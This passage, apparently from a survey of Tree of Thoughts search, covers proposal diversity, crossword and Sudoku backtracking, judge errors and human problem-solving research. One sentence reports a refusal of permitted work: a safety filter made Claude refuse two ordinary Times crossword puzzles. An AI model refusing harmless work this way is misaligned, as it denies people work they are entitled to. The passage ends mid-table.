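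Choosing among five drafts doesn't help if they are all the same, even if the judge is perfect. *LiTS* (Li and Tao, March 2026) reported a similar problem in a tree search on crosswords. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, proposed words in 127 calls, and 81.1% of its proposals were duplicates. The program made the sampling more random whenever it found a duplicate, but this didn't help. Wrong proposals were repeated just as often as proposals overall, so the model wasn't simply settling on the right word.

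The search failed even when Li and Tao replaced the judge with rewards computed from the true answers. They conclude that when a step can be any text, the diversity of proposals limits the search more than the quality of the rewards does. But they measured this only on crosswords, where a step is a single word, and Yao and colleagues recommended proposing short steps as a list. In a small test on database questions, Li and Tao found that the judge was the problem, because it favoured long but incorrect queries. Their conclusion is therefore a plausible hypothesis about prose, and other researchers have tested prose directly.

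In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. At that rate, five independent samples would all contain a river about one time in three. Time was an extreme case, among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The paper responds to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that different models often give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests and argued for fixing this through training. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the strength of that evidence and found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

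The type of prompt makes a large difference. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated stories with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026. It measured variety with a score that roughly counts distinct kinds, averaged over attributes such as setting, narrator and tone. For Claude, 256 independently sampled stories scored only 5.5. Asking for several complete stories in one reply made them more varied but worse. A model judge's average quality score fell from 15.2 to 11.8 out of 20, and only 19% of the stories passed a quality threshold based on the independent samples.

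Asking for a list of plans and writing one story from a randomly chosen plan worked better, reaching a variety score of 8.2 with half as many stories, counting only those that passed the threshold. This revises the 2023 rule, under which Yao and colleagues sampled plans independently because they are long. Current models seem to produce more varied plans when they can see the ones they have already written. The model still writes each story in a separate reply.

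In Geng and colleagues' full method, the model first names four decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting and main character. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit the earlier picks, and so on until it writes the story. The method therefore follows a single path down a tree, choosing each branch at random instead of evaluating the options. With 256 stories, variety rose to 11.8 and average quality to 17.3. Variety fell by a third when the model made the picks itself instead of using the random number generator.

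Varied plans help only if the finished texts follow them. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, express this as a transmission score,

$$T = \frac{I(Y; Z \mid X)}{H(Z \mid X)}$$

where $X$ is the request, $Z$ the plan and $Y$ the finished text. The denominator measures how varied the plans are, and the numerator measures how much of that variety shows up in the texts. If $T$ is close to 0, a vote between plans has almost no effect on the passage. Across five kinds of writing and four models, they found that listing varied outlines and then writing from each one gave more varied texts of similar quality.

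Both teams' main experiments measured variety and average quality but did not have a judge pick the best draft. That untested step matters for Tree of Thoughts because more varied drafts raise $\sigma$ but improve the final passage only if the judge can tell which drafts are good.

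## Pruning dead ends and going back: crosswords and Sudoku

Yao and colleagues first tested backtracking on their third task, 5×5 mini crosswords. The program used depth-first search. It kept filling in one grid until it ran into a problem, then went back to an earlier version.

Each puzzle has five clues across and five down and no black squares, so each of the 25 letters belongs to two words. Yao and colleagues collected 156 puzzles from the website GooBix. Neighbouring puzzles had similar clues, so the researchers tested on every fifth puzzle from the first hundred, 20 in all, and took their prompt examples from the end of the collection.

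### One word at a time

In this task, a thought is a word for one clue, and a state is a partly filled grid. From each state, the program does the following.

1. It turns the words so far into letter patterns for the open clues. With "tasks" as the first word across and "motor" as the second, the first word down (clue: "To heap") has to fit t m _ _ _.
2. It sends the propose prompt five times. GPT-4 replies with words for open clues and a confidence level for each, and the program merges the replies into one list with the most confident suggestions at the top.
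3. It writes the top word into the grid and updates the patterns.
4. For each clue that is still open, GPT-4 judges whether any word could fit both the clue and its pattern.
5. If GPT-4 rates even one clue "impossible", the program prunes the new state and tries the next word on the list. Otherwise it starts again from step 1 with the new state. When a list runs out, it backtracks to the previous state and continues with that state's list.

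In an example from Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 rates "To heap" impossible when the pattern has become t m _ s _. The answer is presumably "amass", which fits the m and the s, so the wrong word is "tasks", which supplied the t. But the rating doesn't show which word is wrong, and depth-first search always undoes the latest step first. If the word that supplied the s went in last, the program removes it and tries alternatives while "tasks" stays in the grid. A mistake in the first word or two can therefore use up a large part of the search.

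The program may not change letters it has already filled in. This keeps the tree at most ten words deep, but the program can remove a wrong word only by backtracking. The search can take at most 100 steps per puzzle. With five candidates at every step, a tree ten words deep would have almost ten million complete paths, so the search covers only a small fraction of the tree. When it stops, the program returns the deepest state it explored, or the first of them if several are equally deep.

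### What pruning and backtracking added

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, best state visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The tree solved four of the 20 puzzles. Yao and colleagues also sampled a chain of thought ten times per puzzle, which produced two correct grids in 200 attempts. Each puzzle changes the tree's score by five percentage points, so the differences in the last column between versions of the search could easily be luck. The word scores are better evidence because they cover 200 words, although words in the same grid tend to be right or wrong together.

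For the "best state visited" row, Yao and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best grid the search had reached. The search had reached the correct solutions to seven puzzles but returned only four of them. For the other three puzzles, it must have returned a wrong grid that was at least as deep. A better rule for choosing the output would have nearly doubled the number of solved puzzles without more searching.

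The version without backtracking got only 20% of words right, barely more than a chain of thought. This is weaker evidence for backtracking than it looks, because this version also ran for at most 20 steps instead of 100 and could overwrite words. Some of the 40-point drop must come from the shorter search. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* has a similar problem, but there the shorter search puts Tree of Thoughts at a disadvantage. Its program, which can rewind to earlier grids, beat Tree of Thoughts on GooBix puzzles with fewer tokens, but only after the tree search had been cut to 20 steps.

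Scores on mini crosswords also depend heavily on the set-up. The best method in *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* got 34.7% of letters and 11.1% of words right, worse than GPT-4 did with plain chain of thought in 2023. The puzzles or the models probably differed, so comparing these scores is a poor way to judge which search is better.

### Correct grids that the judge rejected

Pruning raised the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%, presumably because a search that never prunes spends much of its 100 steps extending hopeless grids. Yet the search without pruning found the solutions to four puzzles, though it returned only one of them. Three of those four were puzzles that the pruning search could not solve in 100 steps. Together, the two searches seem to have found the solutions to ten of the 20 puzzles, compared with seven for the pruning search alone.

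Yao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes rated words "impossible" even when the grid was correct, and they suggest that rare words may be the reason. One answer was "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". They did not check how many of the three missed puzzles failed for this reason, but it is a plausible explanation because the program prunes a state after a single "impossible" rating, even if every other word is right.

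Filling in the words in a different order may not help either. GPT-4 won't propose a word it hasn't learned, so the clue stays open until the crossing words spell out the answer. Until then, the judge has to rate that clue again after every new word.

On crosswords, the judge's mistakes clearly made the search miss solutions, whereas in the Game of 24 the proposer was the bottleneck. Yao and colleagues call better pruning heuristics critical. Proposals can be a weak point on crosswords too. Li and Tao's search, for example, produced many duplicates.

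### The arithmetic of wrong pruning

Suppose that only one path leads to the solution, that it has $d$ steps, and that the judge rejects a correct state with probability $e$ at each step, independently of the other steps. As with a chain of reasoning steps that must all be right, the path survives with probability

$$(1-e)^d$$

| Correct states rejected | 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
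| 1% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 73% | 12% | 0.003% |

A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct states is good enough for the Game of 24 but useless for a 100-step task of this kind. To have an even chance of keeping a correct 100-step path, the judge must wrongly reject less than about 0.7% of correct states.

The crossword program is stricter than a judge with one verdict per state, because it needs a favourable verdict on every open clue. If it fills in ten words one at a time, nine clues are open after the first word, eight after the second, and so on, which adds up to 45 verdicts. With a 2% chance of a wrong "impossible" on each, and independent errors, the correct path survives only 40% of the time. (A search that fills the grid with five words across faces fewer verdicts.)

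Keeping a bad state is less serious than pruning a good one because it only wastes steps. But under a step limit, wasted steps can also keep the search from reaching a solution, which is probably why the search without pruning did worse overall.

Having several routes to a solution helps a lot if the routes are separate. With $m$ paths that share no states, and independent errors, at least one survives with probability

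$$1-\left(1-(1-e)^d\right)^m$$

At $e = 0.05$ and 20 steps, five such paths raise the chance of keeping a solution from 36% to 89%. At 100 steps, a 50% chance requires 117 paths. But paths to a solution often share their first steps. If the five 20-step paths split only after step ten, the chance falls from 89% to 59%, because one wrong rejection in the shared part removes all five.

The formula is too pessimistic when the judge's errors cluster in particular puzzles. In the extreme case, the judge rejects every correct state in 5% of puzzles and none in the rest. Its average error rate per step is still 5%, but it keeps the solution in 95% of puzzles, however long they are. Extra paths and repeated runs no longer help, though, because the same 5% of puzzles fail each time. A word like "agend" comes close to this case. A crossword's ten words can be entered in more than three million orders,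 but if the judge doesn't recognise one of the words, most of those orders may lead to the same wrong rejection.

### Sudoku with an exact checker

One way to avoid wrong rejections is to replace the model's judgement with the puzzle's rules. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) did this for small Sudoku grids, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer. The 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles had no inner blocks, so the only rule was that every row and column must contain each digit once.

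In each round, the program shows GPT-3.5 the current board and prompts it to fill in a few more squares. A checker written in ordinary code tests the new board against the rules, and a memory module stores every board so that the program can return to it. A controller returns the program to the parent board if the new board breaks a rule or if the program has already tried more than five continuations of the current board. The search ends with a solution or after 100 rounds.

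The checker is always right about whether a board breaks a rule, but a board can obey the rules and still be a dead end. Long gives this 4×4 puzzle as an example input:

```
3 _ _ 2
1 _ 3 _
_ 1 _ 3
4 _ _ 1
```

If GPT-3.5 puts a 4 in the second square of the second row, no digit repeats and the checker accepts the board. But the last square of that row now has to be a 2, and its column already has one. The program can detect this conflict only by trying continuations, and the five-continuation limit keeps it from trying forever. That limit can also make the program abandon a good board, so an exact checker doesn't eliminate the risk of losing the solution.

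Long compared the tree search with three simpler prompts on ten puzzles of each size: the puzzle alone, the puzzle with one worked example, and the puzzle with several. The puzzle alone did worst at every size. Long reports that the tree search beat the next-best prompt by 11%, 80% and 60%, which gives these counts.

| Grid | Tree | Best prompt without search |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
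| 4×4 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5×5 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In all three of its failures, the tree search reached the 100-round limit. Long suspects the controller caused the 4×4 failure, because it can't detect whether a board can still be completed.

The comparison favours the tree, which had up to 100 rounds and an exact checker, while the simpler prompts had neither. Best-of-n with the same checker would have been a fairer baseline. If a prompt solves a puzzle half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include a correct one 97% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because GPT-4's failures on the Game of 24 were far from independent. Still, Long's results don't show how much of the gain came from the tree rather than the checker.

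Later work suggests that the checker matters a lot. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (2026) describes a search guided by the model's own probabilities, and treats 4×4 Sudoku as an outlier among its benchmarks. Its explanation is that these probabilities may not track the puzzle's rules, in which case searching mostly rearranges the model's existing mistakes.

Richer feedback also seems to help. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on Sudokus presented as images. The model solved 73 puzzles (36.5%) when a constraint solver gave it feedback step by step, and 45 when it filled in the whole board and learned only whether the result was valid. The feedback differed in both kind and timing, so either could explain the gain.

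Grids as small as Long's are no longer a challenge. According to *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, solves 4×4 Sudokus perfectly without tools but is unreliable on standard 9×9 puzzles. The strongest models improved quickly in 2026 on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles used in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). In April, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of 50 (68%), writing about 28,000 tokens and costing $1.42 per puzzle. Six of its 16 failures were provider errors that left no answer.

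Checking along the way can still make a large difference on puzzles that a model can't solve in one go. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares single answers with working in rounds while a checker tests the model's progress. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of 300 puzzles in a single answer and nine of 30 with checking, while the listed cost rose from $0.05 to $10.89. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, solved one of 300 in a single answer and none of 30 with checking. Exact feedback seems to help little if the model rarely suggests a good move.

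### Crosswords in 2026

Current models can solve crosswords far harder than the 2023 minis, and the best of them do it in one attempt. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) tested them on British cryptic crosswords, where each clue combines a definition with wordplay. In one clue Chatterjee made up, "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)", the note MI goes inside AL, the chemical symbol for aluminium, and the result is reversed to give LIMA, a capital. In the grids of *The Times*, about 44% of the letters in a word have no crossing word to confirm them, so the grid helps a solver less than in a 5×5 mini.

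The test used the seven puzzles of the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship. Each model received each puzzle three times, with the whole puzzle in one prompt.

| Model, one attempt at the whole puzzle | Perfect grids |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 of 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 of 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 21 |

Many of the failures had little to do with the clues. Claude's two failures were refusals by a safety filter, and Gemini 4 Argon failed six times because it kept returning to one or two clues until it ran out of tokens. GPT-6 Astra took a median of four and a half minutes. The models did any trial and error they needed through inner search.

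Results vary more on other crosswords. *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues, 2026) introduced 53 puzzles in 42 languages, built from riddles about local culture. Most have 80 to 100 clues. GPT-6 Astra put 88.3% of the answers in the right squares. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75.6% right when it could list its answers but only 5.4% when it had to fill in the grid, though different instructions may explain part of the gap.

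Saxton-Knight and colleagues also measured how much seeing the grid helped, compared with knowing only the length of each answer. It raised the share of crossings where both words agreed by 9.7 percentage points, but the share of correct answers by only 2.8. Two wrong words can agree on a letter, so matching crossings are an imperfect sign that a partial grid is right.

Chatterjee also built Darmok, a program that solves crosswords by outer search. According to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026), an early version entered the 2025 championship, where it solved two of three semi-final puzzles but gave up on the last with one clue unsolved. That version accepted answers as they arrived, so a confident wrong answer put false letters into the patterns for the crossing clues. It could overwrite individual squares, but this sometimes made things worse. The 2026 system at first worked the same way. Early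 in its development, two models answered "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)" with REPOSITED instead of REDEPOSIT. Later answers overwrote some of the letters, leaving the non-word REDOPISET in the grid with the clue marked as solved.

The 2026 championship version removes whole words instead. After each round of answers from up to three models, it scores every word by which models proposed it and whether it agrees with the crossing words, then rebuilds the grid from the words that pass. It can drop a contradicted word and keep sound words that were added later, whereas depth-first search has to undo the later words first. In paired runs on 40 hard puzzles, the change raised correct clues from 1,156 to 1,174 and cut blanks from 33 to 15.

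At the 2026 championship, Darmok solved all seven puzzles without an error and finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, over three minutes ahead of the human champion. But GPT-6 Astra, one of Darmok's components, running in the background, had completed the same grid 74 seconds earlier. On ordinary championship puzzles, the outer program no longer adds accuracy and is mainly useful as a backup when a model fails. During the final, for example, Google's servers slowed so much that Darmok's main model timed out on 23 of the 30 clues in the first round, and other models supplied 17 of the answers.

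On ten *Mephisto* puzzles, a harder type full of obscure dictionary words, Darmok got 350 of 360 clues right. Three of its four wrong answers involved rare spellings, such as CARDAMUM, which it wrote as CARDAMOM. In a separate test of 463 clues it made two mistakes, and Chatterjee traces both to models choosing the same plausible wrong answer. In one, two models independently gave RABBETS where the answer was RABBITY, and Darmok's scoring counted their agreement as confirmation.

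## How people search by trial and error

Tree of Thoughts bases its view of problem solving on research on people. Yao and colleagues trace this view to the 1950s, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing programs that solved problems by selective trial and error. The programs were meant as a theory of how people solve problems. People examine far fewer states than a computer can, yet they complete long proofs and write large programs. Differences between how people search and how Tree of Thoughts searches might therefore show what the method lacks.

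### Working backward from the goal

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. The rules of logic determine which steps are allowed but not which are useful. They estimate that a program trying every possibility would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

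The Logic Theorist avoided much of this work by working backward from the statement it had to prove. If that statement was B, and the program already had the theorem that A implies B, then proving A would be enough, so A became the new goal. In one example, the program had to prove "p implies p". It had the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom. Earlier in the same search, it had taken p alone as a goal, which was a dead end because p is not always true. The program also compared the shapes of expressions and tried substitutions only in the roughly 10% of known theorems that resembled its goal.

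The program tried to prove the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each, and stored each one for use in later proofs. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, took 15 minutes with one of them as a hint, and failed with none. But stored theorems also added branches to the search, and the extra dead ends could slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems available and 15 minutes with only one of them and the axioms.

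Newell and colleagues took this sensitivity to order and hints as a sign that the program worked as people do. They had no detailed human data to compare it with, and Simon and Newell later called the evidence slender.

### Large spaces and a small memory

Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving* gives the fuller theory as it stood in 1970. A person represents a problem as a space of possible states. Each state is everything the person currently knows about the problem and can recall in a fraction of a second. Guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb, the person repeatedly chooses a state to continue from and a step to take there. In Tree of Thoughts, the judge and the search rule choose the state, and the proposer suggests the steps.

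One common heuristic is means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for a step that reduces it. For example, if the goal contains "implies" where the current expression has "or", the solver looks for a rule that turns "or" into "implies".

People need such shortcuts because they visit only about ten states a minute. Simon and Newell illustrate this with the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The other nine letters allow 362,880 assignments, and someone who tested five a minute would take about 25 days on average to find the right one. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They start with the column they know most about, where 5 + 5 makes T = 0 and carries a 1, and use the result to work on another column. Continuing this way settles six letters without guessing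 and leaves only six ways to assign the last three. The crossword version of Tree of Thoughts instead chose its next word by GPT-4's confidence, which may not lead it to the most constrained clue.

Memory also limits how people search. By Simon and Newell's estimates, short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and storing a symbol in long-term memory takes five to ten seconds. So a person can't keep a long list of promising states in mind and jump to the best one. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can assess, then return to the position on the board and start another line. A chess program that did keep such a list found checkmates more efficiently. When the current state is on paper, people nearly always continue from it and back up only when in serious trouble.

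Both searches in Tree of Thoughts differ somewhat from this. In the Game of 24, the program extends five states side by side, which would overload a person's short-term memory. The crossword search follows one line at a time, as people do, but it backs up one word at a time, while de Groot's players went back to their starting position. These differences aren't flaws in the method, because a program doesn't have to work within the limits of human memory.

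### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists who favour "dual process" theories distinguish a fast, automatic and unconscious mode of thought, System 1, from a slow, deliberate and conscious one, System 2. Yao and colleagues say a language model's token-by-token choices resemble System 1, and they present tree search as a complementary System 2.

Long makes the stronger claim that people solve complex problems through a tree-like process of trial and error. In Long's account, good solvers check every step and go back when a step is wrong or they are stuck. The main evidence is a quotation from the mathematician Terence Tao, who recalls solving hard problems by trying one thing after another until something works. The quotation supports trial and error, but Tao doesn't mention checking every step or going back to an earlier one.

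Neither paper tested its claims on people. The comparison to System 2 is also loose, because the method adds an ordinary program around the model, not a second kind of thinking within it. The program stores states and decides which prompt to send next. GPT-4 still writes its proposals and evaluations one token at a time, just as it writes a chain of thought. "System 2" is a fair description of what the model and program do together, but it doesn't explain how well they do it.

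### What people say while playing the Game of 24

*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a much closer comparison. The researchers asked 640 people to say their thoughts aloud while playing ten rounds of the Game of 24, with three minutes for each. The games came from the website that Yao and colleagues used, but they covered the whole range of difficulty, so the success rates are not comparable with GPT-4's.

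Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned each transcript into a graph whose points are sets of available numbers and whose links are operations or subgoals. A subgoal is a step backward from 24. For example, a player with 4, 4 and 10 left might say, "I have a 4, so I need a 6" to make 24, and then get the 6 from 10 − 4. After dropping silent and irrelevant recordings, the researchers had 4,947 games from 541 people.

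People seldom worked backward by setting a subgoal. Only 9% of the games contained one, and 58% of players never set any. Most subgoals were products, perhaps because only four pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24. Players succeeded in 65% of the games in which they set one subgoal and 53% of those in which they set none. With two or more subgoals the rate was 47%, not reliably different from the rate with none. Working backward may help, but players might set subgoals more often in games that suit this approach, or better players might set more subgoals.

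Tree of Thoughts relies on forward search even more than people usually do, since its proposer only lists steps forward from the current numbers. The 2025 program that solved every one of its games searched backward from 24 as well. Both people and Tree of Thoughts might do better by working backward more, as the Logic Theorist did.

Division gave people the most trouble. Some games can't be solved without it. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 only as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Players solved 20% of the games that required division and 59% of the others. Of the players who failed a game that required division, 47% never tried dividing. These players never proposed the right path, so they can't have misjudged it. This is the best evidence that people and the method really are alike, since GPT-4's results on the game also depended more on the proposer than on the judge.

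People's proposals were also repetitive. Wurgaft and colleagues found that players returned to the same sequences of two or three operations far more often than a program that made the same number of moves at random. These habits presumably save time on most games but get in the way on unusual ones.

The coding has limits. Two of the researchers coded 50 games by hand, and they agreed with each other more than any language model they tried agreed with them. Hand-coding all the games would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude took less than two. A graph can't record a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here", and a player who considered division silently would count as never having tried it. When two other models did the coding, the link between subgoals and success became weaker or disappeared, though those models also made more errors. The gap between 20% and 59% is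 more reliable because it depends only on the game and the player's answer.

Thinking aloud may have changed the results slightly. A control group of 60 people who played silently solved 53% of their games, while those who talked solved 49% of the same games. That difference could be chance. Talkers also took about seven seconds longer per game. But the same games were hard for both groups, so thinking aloud probably slowed people down without changing how they searched.

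### Pruning after a loss

A think-aloud record shows which steps people tried but not why they dropped a line of thought. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) investigated why with a planning task. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box. Every move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers had to plan two to eight moves to maximize their total. With eight moves, there are 256 sequences to compare.

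A few moves carried a large loss of 140 for the first group, 100 for the second and 70 for the third. The largest gain was 140 in every group, and it sometimes came just after a large loss. People in the first group could ignore everything beyond a large loss and still find a best route, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, and especially in the third, ignoring those moves meant missing the best route.

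Huys and colleagues fitted models of planning to the choices. In the model that fitted best, a person imagines a sequence move by move and may stop after any of them, counting the rest as zero. The chance of stopping is higher after a large loss. If that chance is $g$, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 seems to be worth

$$-70 + (1-g) \times 140$$

The true value is 70, but once $g$ exceeds one half, the sequence looks like a loss.

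By the model's estimates, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than after other moves. This pruning was about as strong in the groups where it cost people money as in the group where it didn't. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but that doesn't explain the pruning, because models that allowed for this weighting still fitted better with pruning than without it.

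These people rejected good paths because part of them looked bad, much as the crossword program pruned correct grids because one word looked wrong to GPT-4. But GPT-4 was predicting whether the remaining clues could still be filled in, while people reacted to a loss they had just imagined, whatever came after it. Huys and colleagues conclude that this pruning is a reflex. If so, it doesn't fit neatly into the fast and slow scheme, because people were pruning automatically during deliberate planning.

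### How far ahead people look

When people play a game for the first time, they seem to look barely one move ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play variations on tic-tac-toe, almost all of them new to the players, and compared 9,892 moves with the predictions of three models. The first model searched one move ahead and scored the resulting boards by simple rules about making and blocking lines. The second searched about five moves ahead with a more refined scoring rule, and the third chose moves at random.

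The one-step model described the moves best in 37 of 41 games. On average, it gave about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper model to the moves people made. The deeper model predicted these beginners' moves only slightly better than random choice.

Experience seems to change this, since the one-step model did relatively badly on tic-tac-toe itself, which the players already knew. Collins and colleagues based their deeper model on earlier work with experienced players of four-in-a-row. That game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions on a four-by-nine board, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025). *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) notes that a model of this general kind describes people's choices in the game well, both in the laboratory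 and online.

People also plan further when a puzzle requires it. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people collected gems in puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps. At every level, the model that best matched their moves before they first backtracked was the one that planned exactly as far as the puzzle required. This is compatible with the board game results. An opening move on a large board has dozens of alternatives, and the opponent may have dozens of replies, so each extra step of planning adds many more positions to consider. Late in the games, when there were fewer legal moves, deeper models described the players about as well as the one-step model did.

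Tree of Thoughts doesn't adjust its planning in this way. The programmer decides in advance how many rounds to run and how many states to keep. For example, an easy Game of 24 puzzle gets the same three rounds of equations as a hard one.

The method's judge has a closer human counterpart. Collins and colleagues asked another 238 people to estimate, from the rules alone, how often the first player would win each game. The best model of their answers simulated about six quick, careless games and used the results. It explained 81% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 65% for the deeper model. GPT-4's judge in the Game of 24 similarly relied on a few rough attempts to reach 24 rather than an exact calculation. The model's fit to people's answers doesn't prove that they actually imagine six games, but it suggests that a rough judge can be good enough when the question is simple.

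### What a failed attempt leaves behind

People can use what they learn from a failed attempt in the next one. Yao and colleagues begin describing their method with a quotation from Newell and his co-workers about exploration that "discloses, in turn, more information" until a solution appears. In Simon and Newell's theory, that information becomes part of the solver's state, but a state in Tree of Thoughts includes nothing from other branches. If GPT-4 works out on one branch of a crossword why a word can't be right, the program backtracks, but the prompts for the next branch don't include the reason.

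Long's design included a memory module that stored the whole conversation with the model, from which the program could have drawn hints. Long also proposed training the controller to learn from past searches when to backtrack, but in the Sudoku experiments it followed two fixed rules. Reasoning models have an advantage because their failed attempts stay in the text, where later steps can draw on them.

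What people carry over doesn't always help. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, entering one box meant losing 20, but it often led to the largest gain. When people had only one move left, they couldn't reach that gain, and a different move would have won them 20. They still chose the box about 40% of the time, apparently because it had worked before.

The theory that Yao and colleagues borrowed explained little about learning. Anderson (1993) argues that research on human problem solving would have got further if it had drawn on theories of learning. Ohlsson (2012) still treats heuristic search as central to what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but calls the theory "seriously incomplete" because it doesn't explain where problem spaces and search strategies come from.

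Simon and Newell had raised the same question with a puzzle about a tennis tournament. If 109 players enter and the loser of each match drops out, how many matches does it take to find a winner? Each match removes exactly one player, and 108 players have to go, so the answer is 108. Someone who restates the problem this way doesn't need to search the tree of possible pairings, which would be hopeless.

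In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues chose what would count as a thought in each task before the search began, and the program could not revise that choice. This hardly matters in a puzzle where the steps are obvious. But in a long proof or a large piece of software, finding a useful way to divide up the work can be much of the problem, and more proposing, judging and pruning will not make up for a bad division.

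## How accurate the judge of branches must be

In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 judges partial solutions to problems that it usually can't solve in one attempt. This makes sense only if judging is easier than solving, and for many formal problems it is. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network with a few colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially more work as the network grows, but a program can check a finished one by looking at each link once.

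Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that checking a solution is easier for a language model than producing one. The usual argument is based on the number of steps a correct checking procedure needs, but a language model may not follow that procedure. If it mostly reproduces text similar to what it has seen, as they suspect, it generates a verdict the same way it generates a solution, and the verdict need not be easier to get right.

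The argument also applies only to finished solutions. Judging a partial solution requires knowing whether any continuation of it succeeds, which can be as hard as solving the original problem.

*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Game of 24. The numbers 4, 6, 6 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 9 − 6 − 6. The step 4 + 6 = 10 leaves 6, 9 and 10, and a model judge gave this state a score of 1, the highest of the candidates. But 6, 9 and 10 cannot make 24. The closest they come is their sum, 25, which perhaps misled the model. In another game, the state 4, 4 and 5 scored only 0.7, although 4 × 5 + 4 = 24. A judge can confirm that a state is good by finding one solution, but to be sure that 6, 9 and 10 is a dead end, it has to rule out up to 108 sequences of operations.

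### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could check its own finished answers. In each round, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then used a separate prompt to check and criticise it. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the program returned it. Otherwise, the program added the criticism to a record of all earlier attempts and asked for a new answer, for up to 15 rounds.

They used 100 problems each from Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. The Game of 24 problems were the same hard ones Yao and colleagues had used, and the graphs were small. In Blocksworld, the model had to plan moves that restack a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, such as "succumb" for a move. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of an exact checker. In the simplest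 version, they also dropped the feedback and kept sending the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer.

| | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Checker, "wrong" only | Checker, first error named | 25 plain samples and a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
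| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

The drop from 5% to 3% is only two games and could be chance, but the drop from 16% to 2% on graph colouring is too large to be chance. On both tasks, an exact checker raised the score by more than 20 points, while self-criticism did not raise it. Self-criticism did help on Blocksworld, though less than the checker did.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a reliable check. This fits three of the four tasks, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Specific feedback therefore seems to help when the model can act on it.

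They also measured GPT-4's errors as a judge on a larger set of correct and incorrect answers.

| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
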